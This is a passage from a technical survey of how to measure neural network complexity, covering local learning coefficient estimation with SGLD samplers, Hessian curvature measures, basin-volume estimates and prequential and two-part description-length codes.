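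The chain starts at the bottom of the basin, so its first losses are too low. The period before the losses level off is called the burn-in. Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90% of every chain in their main experiments. Running several chains with different noise shows how much the estimate varies. Lau and colleagues ran four chains for a digit classifier and 20 for a small language model.

A chain needs T batch gradients and one pass over the data to compute Lₙ(w*). Recording the losses takes no extra computation, because computing the gradients already produces them. For their largest networks, Lau and colleagues took 50,000 steps with batches of 500. That is 25 million single-example gradients, or 25 passes over a million examples, and each run took less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor. Computing every gradient on the full data set would have taken 2,000 times as much computation.

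No theorem gives the right T. Lau and colleagues recommend adding steps until the loss stops rising, and warn that even a slow rise can mean the estimate is much too low.

### What the settings do in one direction

A calculation shows how the step size ε, the number of steps and the restoring force affect the estimate. The calculation uses one direction, in which the excess loss is hu²/2, where u is the distance from w* and h is the curvature. This direction should add 1/2 to the estimate.

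With perfect sampling, a direction with curvature h adds ½·nβh/(nβh + γ). This is close to ½ when nβh is much larger than γ and close to 0 when nβh is much smaller. With a million examples and γ = 1, the contribution is half its maximum at a curvature of about 0.000014. With γ = 100, that curvature rises to about 0.0014, so a strong restoring force makes a network look simpler than it is.

A chain also needs about 1/(ε·nβ·h) steps to spread out in this direction. If we stop it earlier, the direction contributes too little to the estimate. But if ε is too large, each step overshoots. The contribution is twice its correct value when ε·nβ·h reaches 2, and the chain diverges at 4. A chain of T steps can therefore only handle curvatures that differ by a factor of up to about 4T.

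For the largest networks of Lau and colleagues, ε was 2 × 10⁻⁸ and T was 50,000. By this calculation, the chain ended before it had settled in directions with curvature below about 0.014, and it would have diverged if any direction had curvature above about 2,800.

The restoring force had little effect in those runs. With γ = 1 and that step size, it takes around 50 million steps to have its full effect. In a completely flat direction the chain spread by only about 0.03, whereas the restoring force alone would have allowed 1. So the length of the chain determined how far it explored. Across a million flat directions, a spread of 1 in each would put a typical sample at a distance of 1,000 from w*, too far to count as local. What determines the region that chains explore in practice is a central open question, according to *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025).

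### Calibration on deep linear networks

Deep linear networks are the natural test because Aoyagi's formula gives their global λ. Lau and colleagues generated random networks in six size classes, from about 1,000 to about 100 million weights, with 54 to 100 runs per class. They gave about half the weight matrices a reduced rank and generated the training data from each network's outputs. The estimates followed the theoretical values closely across this range, both at the parameter that generated the data and at parameters found by gradient training. Furman and Lau present the same calibration. Both papers show the errors only in plots, and some sampling chains diverged in both.

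This is impressive for a method that needs so little computation, but Hitchcock and Hoogland point out a weakness in the comparison. The formula gives the global λ, and the LLC at a randomly generated parameter may be higher. For example, if the first of two 10 by 10 matrices has full rank and the second has rank 5, changing the second alone can move the product in all 100 directions. The LLC at this parameter is therefore 50, while the formula gives 47. An estimate of 47 would match the formula exactly but be 6% too low.

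The data also suited small batches unusually well. The labels contained no noise, so every example's loss and gradient are zero at w*, and different batches give similar losses and gradients near it. The same is true of a second check, in which both papers compared SGLD with a sampler that uses full gradients and rejects inaccurate steps. The network had two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units, and the data sets had between 100 and 100,000 examples. The two samplers agreed at every data set size, and SGLD was much faster on the larger ones. But both samplers started at the same parameter and used the same step size, so their agreement doesn't rule out that both chains were too short.

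### Which samplers do well

Hitchcock and Hoogland built a better benchmark by generating parameters whose exact LLC they could calculate. Their "special" parameters have the lowest LLC possible for the function and lie where many families of optimal parameters meet. Their "generic" parameters are usually less degenerate. The networks with special parameters have up to about 100 million weights. Those with generic parameters have only about 10,000, because calculating their exact LLC requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems.

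They compared plain SGLD with four variants. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD adapt the step size for each weight to its recent gradients. RMSPropSGLD takes its scaling rule from the RMSProp training method, and AdamSGLD resembles the Adam method. SGHMC and SGNHT add momentum to the chain.

Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero. For plain SGLD, however, a significant fraction of chains diverged at those step sizes. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between networks. This fits the calculation above, since smaller steps for steep weights and larger steps for flat ones reduce the range of curvatures a chain has to handle.

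Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSPropSGLD, partly because its failures are easy to notice. If its step size is too large, the loss spikes and the estimate jumps to many times d/2, the theoretical maximum for a model with d weights. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, with no obvious warning. On attention heads in a small language model, where the true values are unknown, plain SGLD sometimes returned plausible but inaccurate estimates, while RMSPropSGLD gave consistent ones.

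No sampler gave accurate estimates at every parameter. Plain SGLD's estimates were accurate at generic parameters but consistently too low at special ones. The two adaptive methods' estimates were consistently too high at generic parameters, though they varied less.

Deep linear networks also lack a kind of degeneracy that matters in other networks. Their LLC is always half the number of directions that lead out of the set of optimal parameters. In general, this is only an upper bound, and the LLC at parameter A is below it. A sampler could therefore pass the whole benchmark without being tested on a case like A.

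### Tests against other known values

The exact algorithm for two weights allows a small test on nonlinear networks. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues ran SGLD on the polynomial networks described earlier, with five chains of 10,000 steps. These are the results for networks that square each unit's input:

| Layers | Exact λ | SGLD estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
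| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

Every estimate was too low, including those for higher powers, and some of the largest cases failed numerically. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used the same settings throughout, so tuning might have helped. With their step size of 10⁻⁵, a chain of this length spreads by only about 0.3 in a flat direction. In the deepest networks the loss hardly rises until the weights are close to 1, so the chains probably never reached the region that determines λ. These networks are far more degenerate than ordinary ones, but they are the only nonlinear examples here with exact answers.

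*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) also found low estimates. One test fitted 500 data points with polynomials of degree up to about 1,000. A polynomial is a regular model, so its LLC should be half the number of its coefficients. The estimates were lower than that, and they fell further when the inputs came from a narrower interval. Lakkapragada suggests that a restricted interval lets different coefficients give the same function, but this can't be right, because two polynomials that agree on an interval have the same coefficients.

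The restoring force explains the result better. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the average of (x³)² is only about 0.002. With 500 examples and γ = 1, the cubic coefficient therefore contributes well under half of what it should to the estimate, and higher-degree coefficients contribute almost nothing. Above degree 500, there are also more coefficients than examples.

Lakkapragada also tested linear networks with two matrices. The estimates followed the predicted quadratic curve as the rank increased, but the coefficients of the fitted curve were 13% and 14% below the theoretical ones.

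### How failures show

A negative estimate is the easiest failure to recognise, because λ is always positive. It means the chain found parameters with a lower loss than w*. This often happens because w* was not a local minimum, which is common when training stops early. With a million examples, a drop in loss of only 0.0005 gives an estimate of −36. Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger restoring force, but shorter chains may explore too little and a strong force hides the shape of the loss.

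Furman and Lau avoid the problem in one experiment by replacing the training labels with the network's own outputs. The current parameter then has zero loss, so it is a global minimum. The estimate measures how degenerate the parameter is as a description of the network's function, whether or not that function fits the real labels.

Steps that are too large usually cause spikes in the loss or numerical overflow. As a subtler check, Lau and colleagues recommend calculating how often an exact sampler would accept the proposed steps and aiming for 90% to 95%. Their instructions for correcting the step size appear to be reversed, because a low acceptance rate indicates numerical error, which smaller steps would reduce.

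Small batches add noise to the gradient, which spreads the chain too widely, though this effect shrinks with the step size. They also make the average loss uncertain. If the losses of single examples have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 2.5 million drawn at random is typically off by 0.0006, which changes the estimate by about 46 when n is a million. Lau and colleagues instead shuffle the data once and go through the batches in order, so that these errors cancel over each full pass.

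The estimate also depends on how the weights are scaled, although λ does not. In a ReLU network, we can multiply one layer's weights by a constant and divide the next layer's by the same constant without changing the function. In both papers, the estimate stayed the same as this constant varied over eight orders of magnitude, but only after the researchers used the known constant to adjust the step sizes. For a trained network, a method like RMSPropSGLD would have to learn the adjustment.

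Because of these problems, researchers often rely only on the order of the estimates. Lau and colleagues compared image classifiers this way, using the same sampler settings for all of them and removing the few runs that diverged or gave negative estimates. The order can be wrong if the errors differ between networks. In the experiments of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues, the two-layer network that cubes its inputs has a λ of 0.188 and the one that takes fourth powers has a λ of 0.150. The estimates were 0.081 and 0.093, which reverses the order.

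### What is proved

Watanabe's 2013 theorem implies that the estimator is unbiased in the limit of infinitely many examples, under the technical conditions of singular learning theory. This result also assumes exact sampling from a bounded neighbourhood in which no parameter has a lower loss than w* and no equally good parameter has a lower LLC.

The practical algorithm departs from this in two ways. First, the restoring force replaces the bounded neighbourhood, and Lau and colleagues only conjecture that the result still converges to the LLC for suitable values of γ. Second, SGLD replaces exact sampling, and the existing convergence theorems don't cover this case because they assume that the gradient doesn't grow too quickly far from the minimum, typically no faster than linearly. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that this assumption fails for deep linear networks, whose loss is a polynomial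 of degree 2N for N layers. In 2011 Martin Hutzenthaler and colleagues proved that the full-gradient version of SGLD diverges when the gradient grows faster than linearly.

A small example suggests why chains can still work despite this problem. In this example, the loss is w⁴, nβ is 72,400 and ε is 10⁻⁵. The steps overshoot and grow without limit once |w| exceeds about 1.2, but typical samples have |w| around 0.04, and the noise in each step is about 0.003. The chain would eventually escape given unlimited time, but no practical run is long enough. A useful theorem would guarantee accuracy for a limited number of steps near w*, and Hitchcock and Hoogland call for local results of this kind.

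### Whether sampling avoids the hardness

Sampling from a non-convex density can take exponentially long. A Langevin chain has to cross a barrier to move between two basins, and the expected time to cross grows roughly as exp(nβ × barrier height). With a million examples, a barrier of only 0.001 multiplies the time by about 10³¹. The LLC estimator avoids this delay because it only needs samples from one basin.

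Staying near a known minimum doesn't remove the worst case, however. The following argument, which is not in any of these papers, turns a satisfiability problem into an average that the estimator is supposed to compute. Take a formula with N variables and at most three literals per clause. Give the model an entry zᵢ for each variable, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false, and k further entries v₁, …, vₖ. Let the excess loss be

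K = (v₁² + … + vₖ²)·g(z),

where g(z) is the sum of zᵢ²(1 − zᵢ)² over all variables, plus a squared penalty for each clause. The penalty is the product of 1 − zᵢ for each plain literal in the clause and zᵢ for each negated one. Then g is zero exactly at satisfying assignments, and if there are none, g is at least 0.008 everywhere.

The starting point, v = 0 with every zᵢ = 1/2, has zero loss and is therefore a global minimum. Each v entry has curvature 2g(z). If the formula is unsatisfiable, this curvature is never small, so each v entry contributes almost 1/2 when nβ is large compared with γ, and the correct average gives k/2. If the formula is satisfiable, the v entries can spread much more freely near a satisfying assignment. When k is large enough compared with N·log(nβ), that region contains nearly all the probability, and the correct average gives less than k/4. Any algorithm, even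 a randomised one, that could always approximate the average to within 20% in polynomial time would therefore solve satisfiability.

The exact LLC at the starting point is k/2 whether or not the formula is satisfiable, because g is positive there. An SGLD chain would probably also return about k/2, unless it found a satisfying assignment. An estimate of k/2 would match the LLC but, if the formula is satisfiable, not the average that defines the estimator. Watanabe's theorem doesn't cover the satisfiable case, because an equally good nearby parameter has a lower LLC, but checking this condition requires solving the satisfiability problem.

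This loss is artificial, and training may never produce one like it. The argument shows that SGLD can't compute the average both quickly and reliably in general unless satisfiability is easy, but it doesn't prove that the LLC itself is hard to compute. The estimator is fast because we stop the chain after a manageable number of steps and average over whatever region it has reached. Unlike the greedy bound on proximate rank, the estimate is not guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound on the true value.

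## Curvature, basin volume and code length as cheaper measures

Estimating the LLC takes thousands of gradient steps, and the result depends on settings that are hard to choose. Several other measures need less computation or less tuning. They use the curvature of the loss at the trained parameter, the size of the region around it in which the network behaves the same, or the number of bits it takes to transmit what the network learned.

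### Curvature

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For a network with d weights it has d rows and d columns, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures in d perpendicular directions. At a minimum none of them is negative. Researchers usually reduce them to one number:

- the trace, which is their sum;
- the spectral norm, which is the largest of them;
- the rank, which is the number that are not zero;
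- the effective dimension, which is the sum of h/(h + z) over all curvatures h, for some positive constant z.

The effective dimension is a smoothed rank. A direction adds almost 1 if its curvature is much larger than z and almost 0 if it is much smaller. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) credits Cleveland with introducing the effective dimension to the spline literature in 1979. If the loss is exactly quadratic and the sampling is perfect, the LLC estimate equals half the effective dimension with z = γ/(nβ).

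For a network with 100 million weights, the Hessian H has 10¹⁶ entries, too many to write out in practice. But we can multiply H by a vector without writing it out, which takes a few times as much computation as a gradient. Hutchinson's method, which *PyHessian* (2019) applies to neural networks, estimates the trace from such products. It draws a vector v whose entries are randomly 1 or −1, computes v·Hv, and averages over many draws. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), the vector (1, 1) gives 7 and (1, −1) gives 3. The average is 5, which is the trace. According to *Hutch++* (2020), the number of products Hutchinson's method needs for a relative error ε grows as 1/ε² and doesn't depend on the size of the matrix, provided that no eigenvalue is negative.

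A related method, stochastic Lanczos quadrature, estimates the sum of any function of the curvatures (*Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, 2026). It uses m products per random vector to build m representative curvatures with weights. The result for that vector is exact if the function is a polynomial of degree below 2m (*Why Transformers Need Adam*, 2024). The method works well for the effective dimension, whose function is smooth unless z is tiny. The rank is harder to estimate because its function jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, and trained networks have many curvatures close to zero.

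Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021), in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, give formulas for the rank of the Hessian in deep linear networks, which they studied at random initialisation and during training. For example, a network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and 10 outputs has 12,000 weights. Their proven upper bound on its rank at initialisation is 4,000, and a formula that matched all their experiments gives 3,900. If the network fits its data perfectly and its matrices have full rank, the part of the Hessian that depends on the errors vanishes and the rank falls to 100. The LLC at such a parameter is half the rank, or 50.

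Half the rank of the Hessian is only a lower bound on the LLC. Near a minimum, a smooth change of coordinates makes the excess loss a sum of squares, one for each nonzero curvature, plus a remainder that depends only on the other coordinates. Each square adds 1/2 to the LLC, and the remainder adds zero or more.

The remainder can matter a lot. For a single weight with loss w⁴, the second derivative is 12w², which is zero at the minimum. The trace, rank and effective dimension are all zero, as they would be for a weight with no effect on the loss. But the loss rises on both sides of w = 0, so the minimum is isolated, and its LLC is 1/4. Parameter A from the first section has a Hessian of rank 3, which gives a lower bound of 3/2 on its LLC, but the LLC is 2.

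The gap can be much larger. Suppose we fit a linear network with five 10 by 10 matrices to the zero function. Where every weight is zero, the loss has no terms of degree below ten, so the Hessian is zero, but the LLC is 30. Curvature also depends on where training stops. For the loss w⁴, stopping at w = 0.1 leaves the loss only 0.0001 above its minimum, but the curvature there is 0.12 instead of 0.

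### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that the rescaling of ReLU layers described earlier can greatly change most curvature measures without changing the function.

Networks that compute the same function can have very different curvature. For example, let the network be a·ReLU(bx) and the true function x, with positive inputs whose average square is 1. The excess loss is (ab − 1)²/2, and the trace of the Hessian at any minimum is a² + b². The trace is 2 when a = b = 1 and 100.01 when a = 10 and b = 0.1, although both networks compute x.

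Dinh and colleagues proved that every minimum with a nonzero Hessian has functionally equivalent minima with arbitrarily large trace and spectral norm. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many curvatures large at once. They also considered arbitrary changes of coordinates, which can make a flat minimum sharp and a sharp one flat. They concluded that we can't infer anything about generalisation from flatness unless we specify how the weights describe the function.

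Rescaling does not affect the rank, which is 1 at both minima in the example. It changes the effective dimension, but only slightly if z is much smaller than all the nonzero curvatures.

Rescaling has limits. In the example, a² + b² can't be less than 2 when ab = 1. *Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020) points out that scaling two layers can't change the ratio between curvatures within a layer, so it can't make every sharp minimum flat. This is a fair argument against treating sharpness as arbitrary, but it doesn't make the raw trace a reliable measure.

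Most replies change the measure instead. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) warns that some measures that are invariant to rescaling whole layers still change when we rescale single units. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) gives a version that is invariant to both. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) treats all parameters related by such symmetries as one point and measures flatness in the resulting space.

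*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) measures curvature relative to the Fisher information matrix, which changes along with the weights. This measure has a drawback in neural networks, where the Fisher matrix is singular. Also, when a network reproduces the true distribution, the Hessian of the expected loss equals the Fisher matrix, so comparing the two reveals little more than their rank.

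A scale-invariant measure isn't necessarily useful, as *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) acknowledges of its own. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested rescaling-invariant measures on modern networks, mostly transformers, and found that they correlated more strongly with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalisation. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) showed that for some two-layer ReLU networks, a solution can be as flat as possible and still fail to generalise. These results give reasons beyond the rescaling problem to doubt that flat solutions are simple.

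### Basin volume

We can also measure the size of the region around the trained parameter where the network behaves similarly, rather than the curvature at one point. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) defines this region as every parameter that we can reach from the trained one in a straight line without the network's outputs changing by more than a set tolerance. The change is measured by the KL divergence between the original and new output distributions, averaged over a set of inputs. This divergence is zero at the trained parameter, so the method doesn't require that parameter to be a local minimum of the loss.

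Ordinary volume doesn't work well here because it can be infinite. Dinh and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the connected region of nearly constant loss around every nonzero minimum has infinite volume, because it extends along the rescaling directions. The straight-line condition excludes these curved extensions, but a weight on a pixel that is always black can still vary without limit. Scherlis and Belrose therefore replace volume with the probability that the network's random initialisation would land in the region.

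This probability can also be converted into a code length. Suppose a sender and a receiver share an endless list of randomly initialised networks. If the region has probability 2^(−b), the first network in the region appears around position 2^b, and the sender needs about b bits to write down that position. A smaller region therefore needs a longer description.

The basic algorithm, from *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019), is simple:

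1. Draw a random direction from the trained parameter.
2. Search for the distance r at which the tolerance is reached.
3. Repeat for k directions and average rⁿ, where n is the number of weights.
4. Multiply by a known constant to get the volume.

For the Gaussian version, step 3 integrates the initialisation density along each direction and averages the results. The method needs no gradients. With 100 directions, 30 trial distances per direction and 1,024 images, it takes about three million single-image evaluations.

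The average is hard to estimate because the distance the region extends in each direction is raised to the power n. In a network with 4,810 weights, a direction in which the region extends 1% further counts about 6 × 10²⁰ times as much. The true average therefore depends on directions so rare that we will almost certainly never sample them.

The error can be very large. Suppose an ellipsoid has 1,000 dimensions, with a radius of 1 along half the axes and 100 along the others. Almost every random direction has a substantial component along the short axes, so it leaves the ellipsoid at a distance of about 1.4 from the center. But a ball with the same volume would have a radius of 10, the geometric mean of the radii. Because volume scales with the 1,000th power of the radius, almost every sample underestimates the volume by about 850 orders of magnitude.

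Large overestimates of the volume are very unlikely. The estimate is correct on average and never negative, so the chance that it exceeds the true volume by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰ is at most 10^(−100). In practice, the estimate gives a lower bound on the volume, and so an upper bound on the description length.

Scherlis and Belrose improve the bound by sampling directions in which the basin extends far more often, and correcting for the change in probability. If the basin is an ellipsoid, the Hessian gives the ideal adjustment to the sampling, and a single sample then gives the exact volume. For large networks, they base the adjustment on the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam training method already stores. Adjustments are easy to compare because a larger estimate is almost certainly more accurate. To their surprise, an adjustment based on the full Hessian hardly helped on a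 small digit classifier, while one based only on its diagonal helped a lot.

For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated probability was one in 10^(360,000,000) at a tolerance of 0.01 nats. This corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, more than the one billion needed to store every weight as a 32-bit number, so it is useless as a bound on this network's description length. Either the estimated probability is still far too low or the initialisation is a poor guide to where trained weights lie.

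Comparisons between networks look more promising. Scherlis and Belrose trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, some of them with an extra term in the loss that rewarded errors on a separate "poison" set. The poisoned networks still fitted the clean training data but did worse on new images. They also ended up with smaller volumes, even when the researchers measured volume only on clean training images. For much of training the poisoned network had the larger volume, and its volume fell below the other network's only after about 30,000 steps. In both Pythia and the image classifiers, volume tended to shrink as training went on.

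When Scherlis and Belrose lowered the tolerance, the volume shrank with an exponent of about n/2, as it would for a regular model. They suggest that the KL divergence or the Gaussian distribution explains this, but the sampling could also produce it. For the loss x² + y⁴, the area within tolerance t shrinks as t^(3/4). But in any fixed direction with some component along x, the x² term dominates at small t, so the squared radius r² shrinks in proportion to t. A finite sample of directions then gives the regular exponent of 1. The observed exponent is therefore not evidence that these networks are regular.

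The rescaling objection also applies in part to this method. If we double a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing weights, the ordinary volume of the straight-line region changes by a factor of 2 for each incoming weight and ½ for each outgoing one. The Gaussian version also changes, because rescaling moves the region to where the density is different.

Martin Dyer and Alan Frieze proved in 1988 that computing the exact volume of even a region with flat faces is #P-hard. Random sampling can approximate the volume of any convex region in polynomial time, but the region around a trained network needn't be convex. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true values.

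### Two-part and prequential codes

Code length measures complexity by the number of bits needed to communicate data. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have a set of images, but only the sender has the labels. If they share a model that gives a label probability p, the sender can transmit that label in about −log₂ p bits, so labels that the model predicts confidently and correctly take few bits. Without a model, each label from ten equally likely classes takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits.

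The receiver doesn't start with the trained network, so the code length must account for it. In a two-part code, the sender transmits the weights and then the labels. Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle is to choose the model that minimizes the total number of bits. A million weights of 32 bits each take 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as are needed to send the 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10 with no model.

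A prequential code never transmits the weights. The receiver runs the same training procedure, with the same random numbers, on the labels that have already arrived. For example, suppose there are 10,000 labels:

- The first 100 go without a model, at 3.32 bits each, for 332 bits.
- Both sides train on these 100. The network then predicts the next 900 at an average of 1 bit each, for 900 bits.
- Both sides retrain on 1,000 labels. The last 9,000 cost 0.2 bits each, for 1,800 bits.

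The total is 3,032 bits, compared with 33,219 without a model, and the receiver can now train on all 10,000 labels to obtain the final network. If each label takes only 0.05 bits to encode with this network, all the labels would have taken 500 bits if the receiver had started with it. The other 2,532 bits are the extra code length used while the network was still being learned. On a graph of the loss against the number of examples, they are the area between the curve and its final value.

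In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) compared such codes on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and MNIST. MNIST has 60,000 handwritten digits for training. The table gives the lengths in thousands of bits. The figures for two-part codes count only the weights.

| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
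| Two-part, compressed network | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Variational | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 45.3 |

The variational code transmits weights with limited precision by encoding a probability distribution over them. It was the usual method at the time, and training minimised its length directly, so its poor result surprised Blier and Ollivier. The network with the best prequential code on CIFAR-10 also classified 93% of new images correctly. This was early evidence that a network with many weights can still compress its data.

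No code can reliably compress random labels, because there are far fewer short messages than possible sets of labels. The chance that a given code saves more than 21 bits on a random set of labels is at most about one in a million. A network that memorises random training labels therefore doesn't compress them, even if its training error is zero.

Prequential codes also use extra bits early on, because a large network trained on a few examples can make confident mistakes, which take many bits to correct. On CIFAR-10, one network predicted new labels better than chance after 1,000 examples but needed 5,000 to offset the extra bits from its early mistakes. Switching between models during transmission reduces this excess.

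An exact prequential code requires retraining the network for every new label. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) retrains it once per block of labels instead, as in the example. If each block doubles the amount of data and training time is proportional to that amount, all the training runs together take about twice as long as the last one. When training passes through the data only once, the code length can be computed from the ordinary loss curve.

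### Whether the price of learning measures the network

The prequential code length depends on the training procedure, so the trained parameter alone doesn't determine it. Two procedures that end at the same parameter have different code lengths if one of them learns faster. We therefore can't compute the prequential code length from only the finished network.

The area under the loss curve and above the final loss also depends on which final loss we subtract. Suppose a network memorises 10,000 random labels. Its final loss on those labels is close to zero, and subtracting it leaves an area of at least about 33,000 bits, which reflects the labels stored in the weights. If we instead subtract its final loss on fresh random labels, where it predicts no better than chance, the area is zero or even negative. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this distinction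 could matter when a network overfits.

They also explain why the price of learning isn't a rigorous bound on the shortest description of the network. The total is an upper bound on the shortest description of the data and network together, but the part we subtract is also an upper bound, so the difference can be too high or too low.

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves a more limited guarantee. The price of learning bounds a description length for the parameter if we measure that length against the distribution of parameters that the training algorithm produces on the given inputs. This answers a question that Blier and Ollivier's work left open, but it makes simplicity depend on the algorithm, since a parameter counts as simple if the algorithm is likely to produce it.

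For regular models, the choice of code matters less. Blier and Ollivier note that, under strong assumptions, the two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes all have the same leading penalty of (d/2)·log₂ n bits. Neural networks don't meet those assumptions. The length of the Bayesian code is the free energy from singular learning theory, so for neural networks its penalty depends on λ instead of d/2.

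### Why the shortest description is uncomputable

The ideal code length would not depend on the training procedure or on how the weights are stored. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it and stops. This length changes by at most a constant if a different programming language is used. For a trained network, the string could be the full list of its weights.

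No algorithm can compute this length. If one could, we could write a program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity is more than a million bits. This program would need only the algorithm, a simple loop and the number 1,000,000. If these take less than a million bits, the program is shorter than the complexity of the string it prints, which is a contradiction. If they take more, we can use a larger number, which adds only a few digits to the program.

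We can still find upper bounds, because the length of any program that prints the string is one. To show that no shorter program exists, we would have to rule out every shorter one, including those that are still running, and no general method can tell whether those will ever stop. Gregory Chaitin proved that every formal system has a limit above which it can't prove a lower bound for any particular string. According to Finzi and colleagues, this limit is often no more than a few thousand, whereas the largest models store terabytes.

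No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, however long it runs. This is a more serious obstacle than NP-completeness, because exhaustive search can always find the proximate rank given enough time.

### Measures for observers with limited computation

Kolmogorov complexity also does not account for how long the shortest program runs. A pseudorandom generator can turn a short seed into billions of digits that no fast algorithm can distinguish from random digits. The generated digits have low Kolmogorov complexity, but a neural network trained on them would learn nothing.

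Finzi and colleagues address both problems by limiting the running time. They consider programs that assign probabilities to data and can do so within T steps. Among these, they choose the program P that minimises

length of P + average number of bits needed to encode the data with P.

For the chosen program, the first term is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure that an observer with this much computation can learn. The second is the data's time-bounded entropy, which measures what looks random to that observer. If secure generators exist, pseudorandom digits have nearly maximal time-bounded entropy, and their epiplexity is close to a constant.

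The time limit makes the minimum computable in principle if we know the distribution of the data. Only finitely many programs are short enough to matter, and we can stop each after T steps. But the number of programs grows exponentially with the allowed length, so Finzi and colleagues search only among trained neural networks.

One experiment used cellular automata, which update a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 by a fixed local rule. The researchers trained language models to predict the state of 64 cells after 48 updates. The three rules are about equally short to write down. Rule 15 had little entropy or epiplexity, because the models soon learned to predict it perfectly. Rule 30 remained unpredictable to the models throughout, so it had high entropy but almost no epiplexity. Rule 54 had the most epiplexity, and the models kept getting better at predicting it with more computation.

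Epiplexity can be estimated in two ways. The area under the loss curve takes less compute but has the weaknesses already described. Requential coding is more rigorous. It encodes a "student" network that learns from data generated by a "teacher". At each step, the sender uses only enough bits to cover the difference between the two networks' predictions, plus a small overhead. No bits are spent on the randomness of the data, and the receiver can rebuild the student exactly. The total number of bits is therefore an upper bound on the student's description length, though not on the teacher's.

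A valid code gives an upper bound on the smallest possible sum of the two terms, but not on the epiplexity itself, because the best program might be longer than the student's code and predict the data better. The estimate therefore depends on how thoroughly the researchers search over network sizes, amounts of data and training settings.

Each candidate in that search requires a training run. Training a network with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, or 1.9 × 10¹⁷ for 31 million weights and a billion tokens. Requential coding is typically two to ten times slower than the prequential estimate, because the teacher has to generate the student's data. In the experiments, the prequential estimate was usually several times larger than the requential one, but the two ranked data sets similarly. Finzi and colleagues recommend the prequential version for rough rankings, especially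 when a loss curve from an expensive training run already exists.

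## How well the estimates track complexity in experiments

We can test an estimate of complexity by comparing it with exact values where they are available, with how far the network can be compressed, with changes in what the network computes during training, or with the network's performance on new data. Only the comparison with exact values shows whether the estimate is accurate, because a badly biased estimate could pass the other tests if it still ranked the networks correctly.

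The LLC estimates were close to the exact values for deep linear networks but 10% to 75% too low for small polynomial networks. Nobody knows the exact LLC of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, so researchers have to rely on the other comparisons there.

### A short code for singular models

The main evidence on compression comes from *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, a preprint of October 2025 by Einar Urdshals, Edmund Lau and colleagues. It begins with a theorem that extends the minimum description length principle to singular models. Suppose a sender and a receiver share an architecture, and the sender wants to transmit n examples. They can use a two-part code:

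1. Agree on a finite set of probability distributions, chosen so that everything the network can represent lies within a small distance ε of one of them.
2. For each distribution in the set, find the fraction of parameter space that comes within ε of it, and give it a code word of −log₂(fraction) bits.
3. Send the code word of the distribution closest to the best fit, followed by the data encoded with that distribution.

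The best choice of ε is proportional to 1/n. A finer set makes the code words longer but hardly shortens the encoded data. The ideal message would require knowing the true distribution in advance. The theorem states that, with the best ε, the message is longer than this ideal by the same penalty as in the free-energy expansion, with leading term λ·log n.

The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and that the network can represent their true distribution. Successive words in a text are far from independent. The researchers call this a severe weakness of the theory for language, and they work around it by treating each full context window, the longest stretch of text the model reads at once, as one example.

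The step from this theorem to practical compression is less secure. Quantisation rounds every weight to a grid with spacing h, so each grid cell has a volume of about h^d in a network with d weights. The researchers require this volume to be no larger than the volume of parameters with excess loss below ε. This gives a requirement of about

(λ/d)·log₂(1/ε) bits per weight,

which grows linearly with the LLC. But a cell can have a small enough volume and still stick out of the low-loss region. Suppose there are two weights, each between 0 and 1, and the excess loss is the squared error in the first. Then λ = 1/2, and for a tolerance of 2⁻¹⁶ the formula gives 4 bits per weight. Rounding the first weight to 4 bits can raise the loss to 64 times the tolerance, and we actually need 7 bits. A code that spent 7 bits on the first weight and none on the second would average 3.5, in line with the formula,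 but ordinary quantisation uses the same grid for both. The formula therefore suggests a relation between the LLC and quantisation without proving one.

### Compressing the Pythia models

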